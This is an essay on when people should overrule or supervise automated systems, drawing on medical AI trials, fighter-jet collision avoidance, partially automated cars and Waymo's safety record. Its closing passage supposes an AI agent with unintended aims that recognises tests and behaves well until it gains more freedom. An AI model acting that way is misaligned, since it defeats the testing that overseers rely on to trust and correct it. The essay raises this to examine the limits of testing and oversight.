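People who won't hand a decision over completely may still accept a machine they can overrule. This compromise is common. The driver of a partially automated car watches the road while the car steers, a radiologist can reject what an AI finds on a scan, and some laws require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions.

The compromise works only if she overrules the machine at the right times. She can go wrong by overruling it when it is right or by failing to stop it when it is wrong. Suppose the machine is right in a share m of cases. The supervisor catches and corrects a share c of its mistakes, but also overrules a share f of its correct decisions. Together they are right in a share

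m × (1 − f) + (1 − m) × c

She improves on the machine only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds:

(1 − m) × c > m × f

The table shows the results of 10,000 decisions when a supervisor catches half of a machine's mistakes and overrules 2 percent of its correct decisions.

| Machine's accuracy | Machine's mistakes | Mistakes she corrects | Mistakes she adds | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
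| 70% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 140 | 83.6% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 93.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 97.5% |

She greatly improves the accuracy of the two weaker machines but lowers that of the best one, although she is equally good at her job in all three rows. The best machine makes few mistakes for her to catch and many correct decisions that she could wrongly overrule. With these rates, she lowers total accuracy once the machine is right more than about 96 percent of the time.

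The table gives every mistake equal weight, though mistakes often differ in how much harm they do. A passenger who stops a driverless car for no reason loses a few minutes, while one who fails to stop it in an emergency may be hurt. The supervisor in the last row would be worth having if each mistake she corrected would have done ten times as much harm as each one she added.

### Doctors who discount an AI's advice

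*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors who treat skin conditions. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own answer.

The doctors were right 70.8 percent of the time before they saw the AI's answers and 82.6 percent afterwards. The counts in the paper imply that the AI alone was right 87.5 percent of the time, so the doctors would have been right more often if they had always copied it.

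The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those (c = 34 percent). It was right in the other 644, and the doctors reached a wrong answer in 67 of those (f = 10 percent). Doctors can improve on an AI this accurate only if c is more than seven times f, and here it was about three times f.

In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the AI's correct one. This looks like people discounting good advice, but the doctors also made the opposite mistake. They gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they had been right and the AI wrong. Most of these involved citations. When a doctor thought that a cited passage supported the AI's wrong answer, she abandoned her own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when she saw no such support. (These numbers are small, and the researchers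 did not vary the citations at random.)

The AI may have had an unfair advantage, because the questions came from public collections and its developers could have trained it on them. The researchers also tested the same underlying model on recent case reports that it could not have seen, asking for a diagnosis in its own words. It was right only 62 percent of the time, even with access to medical texts. Those questions were harder in other ways too, but a doctor with a new patient may have better reason to trust herself than the main result suggests.

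Two earlier trials also found that doctors with an AI scored below the AI alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs and pointed out where the two differed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked with or without access to a language model.

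| Trial | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial of 50 doctors | 74% | about 90% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

(Everett's abstract gives 90 percent for the AI alone. The score comes from only 30 of its answers, and the difference between the AI and the doctors who used it could be due to chance.)

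In 2024 the AI hardly helped the doctors, while in the later trials it raised their scores more than halfway to its own. Distrust probably doesn't explain all of this change. The doctors in 2024 had to work out what to ask the model, and some may have asked badly. In the later trials, the doctors saw the AI's full answer as part of the procedure.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

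Seeing an AI's answer doesn't always help people, even when the AI is more accurate than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates. By a standard measure, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' judgments about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average.

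Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI helped when the radiologists had been unsure, but did harm when they had been confident that nothing was wrong or when its own estimate was uncertain.

The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated it as independent of their own estimate, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in five has a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60 percent, and the AI gives 60 percent because of the same shadow. The AI's estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 60 percent. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will go up to 90 percent.

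Automation neglect alone could not have cancelled the benefit. In the researchers' model, someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still gains from seeing its opinion, just less than she could. So a radiologist who fails to benefit may be misunderstanding where the AI's opinion comes from, rather than overrating herself.

There is some evidence that people's confidence matters as well. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) compared how confident the same 227 radiologists were with how often they were right. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between the two gained more from the AI. But the measure treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so the result doesn't show that overconfidence in particular is harmful.

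People may also behave differently when they use an AI at work for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12 percent by the second.

The researchers say this could mean that radiologists learned how good the AI was or that they stopped checking it properly. We can't tell which from the rejection rate without knowing how often the AI was right. According to averages the researchers cite, such systems find 88 percent of clots and correctly clear 86 percent of clot-free scans. If one scan in ten shows a clot, a system with those averages would flag 88 real clots and 126 false ones in every 1,000 scans, so radiologists should reject about 59 percent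 of its flags. The hospital's system may have been much better. But even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of its flags and others accepted nearly all of them. Unless these radiologists saw very different patients, they can't all have been using it well.

### Fighter pilots and a machine that overrules them

The US Air Force has tried the reverse, letting a machine overrule a person. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of direction or passed out in a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of deaths in F-16 fighters to such crashes. Warnings did not solve the problem, partly because an unconscious pilot can't respond to them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control, rolls the aircraft level, pulls it up and returns control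 to the pilot.

Engineers had been developing the system since at least 1983. It "met fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite its potential to save lives, according to ASASI's slide presentation *Distrust of Automation* (2017). Overconfidence seems to have played some part. Koltai, Ho and colleagues found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some decision makers still believed good pilots don't crash and therefore don't need such a system.

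Pilots also had the more practical objection that a machine that took the controls too early could ruin a mission. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the engineers addressed this by ranking their requirements. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then avoid the ground.

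To find out what pilots would consider too early, the engineers had them fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rate how anxious they had been. Based on these flights, the engineers set the system to act when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a crash. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it doesn't act sooner than they would themselves. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as the moment approaches, and pilots already know the manoeuvre from training. They can also switch the system off.

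An alert pilot would normally pull up before the system acts, so it takes control mainly from pilots who no longer have it. This should make the control premium very small. A pilot can also accept the system without thinking less of his own flying, because even an excellent pilot can pass out.

The laboratory credits Auto-GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s. One of the pilots, a trainee with the call sign Ocho, passed out during a practice fight. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he recalls "just waking up and hearing 'recover.'" The system had already levelled his aircraft and raised its nose, with a few thousand feet to spare.

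The evidence that the design led pilots to accept the system comes largely from interviews with 15 test pilots. They had flown with the system and seen it work, so they may have trusted it more than other pilots did. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively.

### Why people are bad at watching for rare failures

Auto-GCAS has to recognise only one kind of emergency. More often, a person has to watch a machine for failures that its designers did not foresee. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people do this job badly.

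Her argument starts with how designers divide the work. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

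Taking over is also hard. The supervisor needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong, but skills fade without practice, and an expert who has spent a long time watching may handle the controls like a beginner. She also lacks a detailed picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a supervisor in an emergency may have seconds.

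An operator may be unable to judge a machine's decisions even when she is paying attention. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, an operator who disagrees with it has no reliable way of knowing which of them is right. Bainbridge calls supervising such a computer "an impossible task".

In the table at the start of this section, the supervisor catches half of the machine's mistakes, no matter how rare they are. If Bainbridge is right, a supervisor will probably catch a smaller share as the machine improves, because she gets less practice and has less reason to stay alert. An inattentive supervisor will also overrule fewer correct decisions, so total accuracy may not fall. But she will then be doing very little, and it will be a mistake to rely on her to prevent a disaster.

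Bainbridge also describes a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. Bainbridge attributes this to the job of watching a machine, which is boring but carries great responsibility, and gives workers no chance to keep up the skills they need for it. This explanation is more sympathetic to the operators than the overconfidence or love of control that an observer might suspect.

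In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge suggests measures including letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, training them on simulators, and shutting the process down automatically when a failure happens too fast for people to handle. Operators of the most reliable machines may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

Her paper is an argument based on earlier research and industrial experience, and it does not test how often supervisors fail. Some of it may be dated, since computers have become much better at detecting their own faults. But millions of people with no special training now do the same job in partially automated cars.

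### Drivers who trust themselves to step in

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of people who regularly used one of three partial automation systems. Fifty-three percent of users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42 percent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users of all three said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than without it.

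The partial automation systems Super Cruise and Autopilot can lock out drivers who don't pay attention. According to Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022), about 40 percent of users of these systems said theirs had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not come back on.

Inattention is dangerous because it lengthens the takeover time, the time between when a driver needs to take over and when she has control. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 94 metres in the three seconds a driver might need to look up from her phone, understand the problem and start braking. For the reasons Bainbridge gives, the driver may need even longer to respond correctly, since braking is a mistake if the danger is behind her.

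A driver who is sure she will intervene in time is overestimating her control, so she relies on the machine too much. Suppose she has 4 crashes per million miles when she drives herself. Over the same distance, a partially automated system makes 20 mistakes that would each cause a crash if nobody intervened. She thinks she would catch 19 of them, leaving 1 crash, so she uses the system. If she catches only 14, she will have 6 crashes instead of 4. She would have to catch more than 16 for the system to make her safer.

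Under the delegation rule, this driver's overconfidence lowers M, the crash rate she expects with the machine, whereas overrating her own driving would lower S, the rate she expects without it. The control premium may not deter her either, because she can still take over whenever she likes. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were similarly more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its answers, even slightly.

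The same person might turn down a driverless taxi because she trusts her own driving, then read her messages in a partially automated car because she trusts herself to look up in time. If the taxi were a Waymo, she would be safer doing the opposite, because Waymos crash far less often than human drivers and don't need their passengers to step in.

Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) reports a survey in which users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were more likely than ProPILOT users to say they could do other activities better with the system on. This suggests that some owners misjudge themselves, but it doesn't prove that they overrate their ability to take over. They may instead overrate the car and think it will hardly ever need them. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to ask drivers how often they expect the car to need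 them and how often they expect to react in time, then test both.

The differences between the systems may reflect their design. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that ProPILOT stays on when the driver adjusts the steering, whereas Super Cruise and Autopilot stop steering. Drivers who can steer along with the system may feel that driving is still their job. Having to hold the wheel explains the pattern less well, because Autopilot also required it, yet 42 percent of its users treated their cars as self-driving. But Nissan buyers may also differ from Tesla or Cadillac buyers.

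### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

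The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.5 is half the typical spread in scores. A negative number means people and AI did worse together.

| People with AI, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 |
| People alone, where they were better than the AI | +0.46 |

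People did better with an AI than alone, but on average it would have been better still to leave the decision entirely to whichever of the two was more accurate. This shortfall came from the experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the people.

In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people helped by an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about 55 percent of the reviews on their own and 69 percent with the AI's help. With birds, they were right 81 percent of the time on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when the AI is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves.

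This is a plausible explanation, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and their results varied enormously. Comparing a combination with whichever partner scored higher also creates a small bias against the combination, because the higher score is partly luck. That bias can't explain why combinations did well where people were better than the AI and badly where the AI was better, since it should lower both results.

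The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (−0.27) but seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, though this could be due to chance). Safety-critical decisions are mostly choices between options. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant difference.

The later trials with doctors fit the pattern. The AI was better than most of the doctors, and doctors using it did worse than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews several such trials, also notes that adding a doctor did not automatically improve on the AI. AI has advanced much since June 2023, so it probably now outperforms people at more of the tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues covered. If so, giving a person the final decision would lower accuracy more often than it did in their data.

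Even an expert who is less accurate than an AI may know something it doesn't. When Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues statistically combined radiologists' estimates with an AI's, the result was more accurate than the AI alone (0.88 compared with 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The radiologists had useful information, partly from the patients' medical histories, but were bad at combining it with the AI's estimates.

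Instead of a person, a machine might combine the human's judgment with its own. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists did better with an AI's support, and the AI also became more accurate with the radiologists' support.

Another option is to divide the cases between radiologists and AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues calculate that most should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. One of them, Rajpurkar, argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. In a press release from the RSNA (2025), a society of radiologists, he said doctors were "stuck between distrust and dependence". Researchers have tested this kind of division less than supervision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of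 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in new US policies on government AI, but questions whether it is enough to keep anyone accountable.

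Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that nobody has properly examined this assumption. If people can't, a human reviewer gives false reassurance and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

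The research on doctors and drivers gives Green's criticism a good deal of support, but one possible reply among several is that human oversight may be better compared with people working alone. If a hospital or a court would not let an AI decide by itself, the choice is between a person with an AI and a person without one, and people with an AI did much better than people alone in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. This defends human oversight where the law or public opinion rules out full automation, but it doesn't show that the law should do so.

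Article 14 explicitly mentions the danger of relying on a system too much, but awareness alone may not help. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate even when they could see a visual explanation of it. Chanda and colleagues cite another in which flawed advice made doctors less accurate despite training in how to use AI.

A better reply is that a supervisor doesn't have to catch every mistake if she can stop the whole system. Suppose an algorithm develops a fault and makes ten bad decisions, and its supervisor has only a 30 percent chance of noticing each one. She will correct about three of them. But her chance of noticing at least one is

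1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97

or 97 percent, provided that noticing one doesn't depend on noticing another. If she then suspends the system until somebody has investigated, she can prevent all the later mistakes. This works for an algorithm that handles many benefit claims, where no single error is likely to be a catastrophe. It is much less use in a car, where the first mistake she misses may kill her. It also fails if all ten mistakes look convincing for the same reason, as the AI's wrong answers did when its citations seemed to support them.

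A regulator could find out whether oversight works by testing supervisors on old cases with known answers, as the researchers did with the radiologists, and measuring c and f. This avoids adding false failures to a working system. Bainbridge warns against doing that to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting the system. The test has to be large if the system is good. An algorithm that is right 99 percent of the time makes only about ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, too few to distinguish a supervisor who catches half of them from one who catches a third.

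## Reasons to keep control that do not depend on overconfidence

A driver who judges her own skill correctly and does not care whether she does the driving can still have reasons to refuse a driverless car. She may think that nobody yet knows how often these cars kill people, or that companies compare them with drivers who are worse than she is. She may also accept the published figures but object to something they leave out.

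### How many miles it takes to measure a death rate

Road deaths are so rare per mile that even a long record without one proves little. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, calculated how long the record would have to be. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate, r, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be approximately

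e^(−r × n)

To be 95 percent confident that the fleet's true rate is lower, we need n to be so large that this chance is only 5 percent:

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock noted that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone. By the end of June 2026, however, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

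The target fatality rate has hardly changed since 2013. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, which would raise the required distance to 303 million miles.

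But these distances apply only to a fleet with no deaths, and at least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by June. In the first crash, in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo (Humanoid Liability, *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*). In the second, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and landed in the path of another car (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*). A third person died this August in Dallas, when a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026).

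None of these crashes seems to have started with a mistake by the Waymo. However, Reyes Law's *Has Waymo Caused a Fatal Crash?* warns that federal crash reports often contain the company's own descriptions and don't establish who was at fault. A fair comparison still has to include these deaths, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

Each death increases the distance needed:

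| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

With two deaths in 271 million miles, Waymo had driven less than half the distance needed to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the human rate, it would have had about three deaths, with a 43 percent chance of two or fewer. Deaths alone therefore don't show whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

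This test is somewhat biased against Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles are in the crash, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Human drivers in the areas IIHS studied would have been in about one fatal crash per 50 million miles, or roughly five over the distance Waymo has now driven. At that rate, the chance of two or fewer would be about 12 percent, which is encouraging but not proof.

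Measuring the death rate precisely will take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20 percent would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to accumulate if the cars were as deadly as human drivers. At Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles every three months, that would take more than 40 years. A person who won't accept the cars without such an estimate is asking for evidence that only widespread use could produce.

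She has other evidence to go on. Waymo's cars have had very few serious crashes for the distance they have driven, and it would be odd if a car avoided nearly all serious injuries but not deaths. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. (These are simulations by a company with an interest in the result.)

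*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) takes account of what engineers know before a car reaches the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety specialists, a researcher argues that this approach is more realistic because nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first.

A simplified example shows how much prior evidence can help. Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and they think the only other possibility is that it is no better than people. They would reach 95 percent confidence after only 76 million miles without a death. One death would raise the required distance to 311 million miles, because a death is ten times as likely if the car is no better than people. With two deaths in 271 million miles, their confidence would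 fall to about 56 percent. Prior evidence therefore makes a clean record more convincing, but it doesn't remove the doubt about Waymo's death rate.

All these calculations assume that the car doesn't change. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that it is hard to draw firm conclusions because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of its total and that it tests each new version before release. If every update reset the count to zero, nobody could ever collect enough miles.

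### Whether a careful driver is safer than the car

By Goodall's estimate, drivers who are sober, rested, attentive and cautious have about a third fewer crashes than average. The difference is probably larger for deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite older federal figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. If all of those crashes disappeared, the death rate would fall to

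1.09 × (1 − 0.535) = 0.51 per 100 million miles

This estimate probably makes the careful driver look safer than they are. Kalra and Paddock note that some crashes involve more than one of these factors, and that a factor can be present without causing the crash. A sober driver can also die because somebody else is drunk. And since impaired drivers cover some of the miles, the remaining deaths should be divided by fewer miles. If impaired drivers cover a tenth of all miles, the rate for everyone else is 0.56. Police probably miss some distraction, which would lower the estimate. A careful driver can therefore reasonably claim, at best, about half the average death rate.

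A company would need about 590 million miles of driving without a death, or 1.24 billion with two deaths, to show that its cars are less deadly than a safer-than-average driver. Nobody has that evidence, so such a driver can truthfully say that a driverless car may be more likely to kill someone than she is.

Her case is much weaker for serious injuries. If she also avoided 53.5 percent of crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, she would have had about 27 over the distance Waymo has driven. Average drivers would have had 58, and Waymo had three. To match Waymo, she would have to be about 19 times safer than average.

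Waymo says it would be valuable to compare its cars directly with unimpaired drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers drive in each city. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober and looking at the danger.

The nearest real comparison is with drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of newer cars. These figures imply that drivers of newer cars had about 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. A careful owner of a new car therefore has some advantage, but a small one compared with Waymo's.

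A person might also refuse a driverless taxi because she has a safer way to travel. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of people on public transport. Someone who takes the train instead of a Waymo may be making the safest choice, however she rates her own driving.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

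Suppose each of 1,000 drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck at a junction on any given day. On average, one gets stuck each day, and ten would almost never get stuck on the same day. Now suppose 1,000 driverless cars share a software fault that stops all of them on one day in 1,000. The average is still one car a day, but on the bad day all 1,000 block the roads, perhaps in front of ambulances. Each passenger is as likely to get stuck as each driver was, so shared faults give a city more reason for caution than they give a passenger.

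During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more confirmation requests than its remote staff could answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks early on and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. According to Fortune (2025), some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

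The cars still did better that night than they appeared to in videos. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and, as Slotkin notes, none crashed and nobody was injured. Waymo accepts that its cars added to the congestion in some places, but attributes most of the gridlock to the dark signals. When officials asked residents to stay off the streets, the company paused its service and had its cars park. It later changed the software so that cars would have information about a regional power cut and could cross more decisively.

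Critics were more worried about the next emergency. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," the safety researcher Philip Koopman said in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). He and another researcher, Missy Cummings, want robotaxi companies to obtain further permits once their fleets reach a certain size, to ensure they can handle large failures.

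A similar failure happened in China without a power cut. In March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded on an expressway and that there were minor collisions but no injuries.

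Stopping is a sensible response to most faults, but it isn't always safe. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Other road users seem to have caused most of the crashes. Where the Waymo may have contributed, it had nearly always stopped in the wrong place or for too long. One car took a wrong turn onto a freeway it wasn't ready to use and stopped in a traffic lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

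Waymo's millions of miles provide little evidence about how its fleet would perform in citywide emergencies, because it has been through very few of them. If the fleet gets through one without hurting anyone, we can be 95 percent confident only that its chance of hurting someone in the next is below 95 percent. After ten such emergencies without injuries, that upper limit would still be 26 percent.

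On the other hand, a shared failure would have to be very bad to outweigh the everyday benefit. By Waymo's count, its cars have had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. A failure would have had to cause at least 55 such crashes to cancel that benefit, and none have been reported from the failures so far. But delays to ambulances could also lead to deaths that crash counts miss. Streetsblog USA makes this criticism of the IIHS study, which covers only collisions.

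A company can also correct a fault across its whole fleet, whereas each human driver has to learn separately, but these corrections sometimes fail. Sataua reports that California restricted Waymo's freeway service in May 2026 after incidents around road works. The company made changes and gradually resumed the service from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame. Six days later the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order also cited a car that had tried to get around police vehicles slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in these incidents. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

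### Responsibility, consent and reversing a decision

A person can accept that driverless cars would kill fewer people and still want someone to be held responsible for each death. A court can hold a drunk driver responsible for killing someone, but a death caused by a driverless car may result from a combination of choices by engineers, managers and remote staff, none of whom did anything that would justify punishment.

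Even minor incidents raise this problem. Some Waymos have been hit while parked where stopping is illegal. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Understanding AI that one could ask whether the stop was lawful or whether a taxi would stop there. A human taxi driver who stops illegally can at least explain her reasons and pay the fine.

The usual reply is that a company is easier to hold to account than most drivers. It has cameras on every car and the money to compensate victims, and a court can order it to change its whole fleet. Legislators could also make the company liable for any crash its cars cause, even if no individual was to blame. People who think justice requires a guilty person would not be satisfied, but they would have to explain why having someone to punish is worth additional deaths.

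A separate objection is that pedestrians, unlike passengers, never consented to share the street with driverless cars. One reader commented under the Understanding AI article, "[W]ho asked the citizens if this is what we wanted". Pedestrians never consented to the risk of being killed by human drivers either. The reader's complaint is more persuasive as a demand for public decisions about where the cars may drive than as a reason to forbid them.

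Bonnefon raises a harder version of this objection. If driverless cars killed five people where human drivers would have killed seven, some of the five might have survived if they had driven themselves. He asks whether it is acceptable for them to be "sacrificed for the sake of the greater number" and answers that it may be. Keeping human drivers also sacrifices the people whom the cars would have saved. The main difference is that some of the five lose the chance to protect themselves, which matters most to careful drivers.

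Driverless cars could also move risk from one group to another. Bonnefon gives the example of how much space a car leaves when passing a cyclist. One driver's habits hardly affect the national figures, but if tens of thousands of cars are programmed to leave cyclists slightly less space, more cyclists and fewer passengers may die. He thinks the public should decide which shifts are acceptable, as the European Union did when it banned bull bars, metal guards on the front of a car. British experts had estimated that bull bars killed two or three more pedestrians a year in the United Kingdom. So far there is little sign that Waymo protects its passengers by putting other people at greater risk. By its own figures, its cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists.

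Whether a decision can be reversed can matter more than how good it looks at first. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a machine will save 100 lives a year and a 10 percent chance that it will cost 1,000. If she can't withdraw it for ten years, she should expect to lose 100 lives by approving it:

(0.9 × 100 × 10) − (0.1 × 1,000 × 10) = −100

If she would discover a bad machine after a year and could then ban it, she should expect to save 800:

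(0.9 × 100 × 10) − (0.1 × 1,000 × 1) = 800

So she should refuse the machine in the first case and approve it in the second, even though her beliefs about it are the same.

The decision to allow driverless taxis is still fairly easy to reverse. California took only six days to remove Waymo's cars from its freeways, and passengers could use other taxis. Reversal will become harder if people stop learning to drive, because human drivers couldn't quickly take over again once most people had lost the skill. A city could keep the decision reversible by preserving other forms of transport, which would be a much smaller sacrifice than refusing the cars.

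### Machines whose aims are in doubt

A driverless car does one job in an area its maker has chosen, and outsiders can count its crashes. Most of its trips next month will resemble last month's, so its record is a good guide to how it will perform. A general-purpose AI agent may write software one day and handle a company's payments the next, and people keep giving it new tasks and more access, so its record is a much weaker guide to how it will handle new situations.

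Suppose an agent behaves harmfully only in a situation that arises once in 100,000 tasks. If a company tests it on 10,000 ordinary tasks, there is a 90 percent chance that the situation never comes up. The agent would then have a perfect record, but over a million tasks the company should expect about ten harmful actions.

More testing helps if an agent behaves the same in tests as in use. When a car drives into road works by mistake, its engineers can try to reproduce the error. But an agent with aims its developers did not intend might recognise a test and behave well until it has more freedom, in which case greater competence would make it more dangerous.

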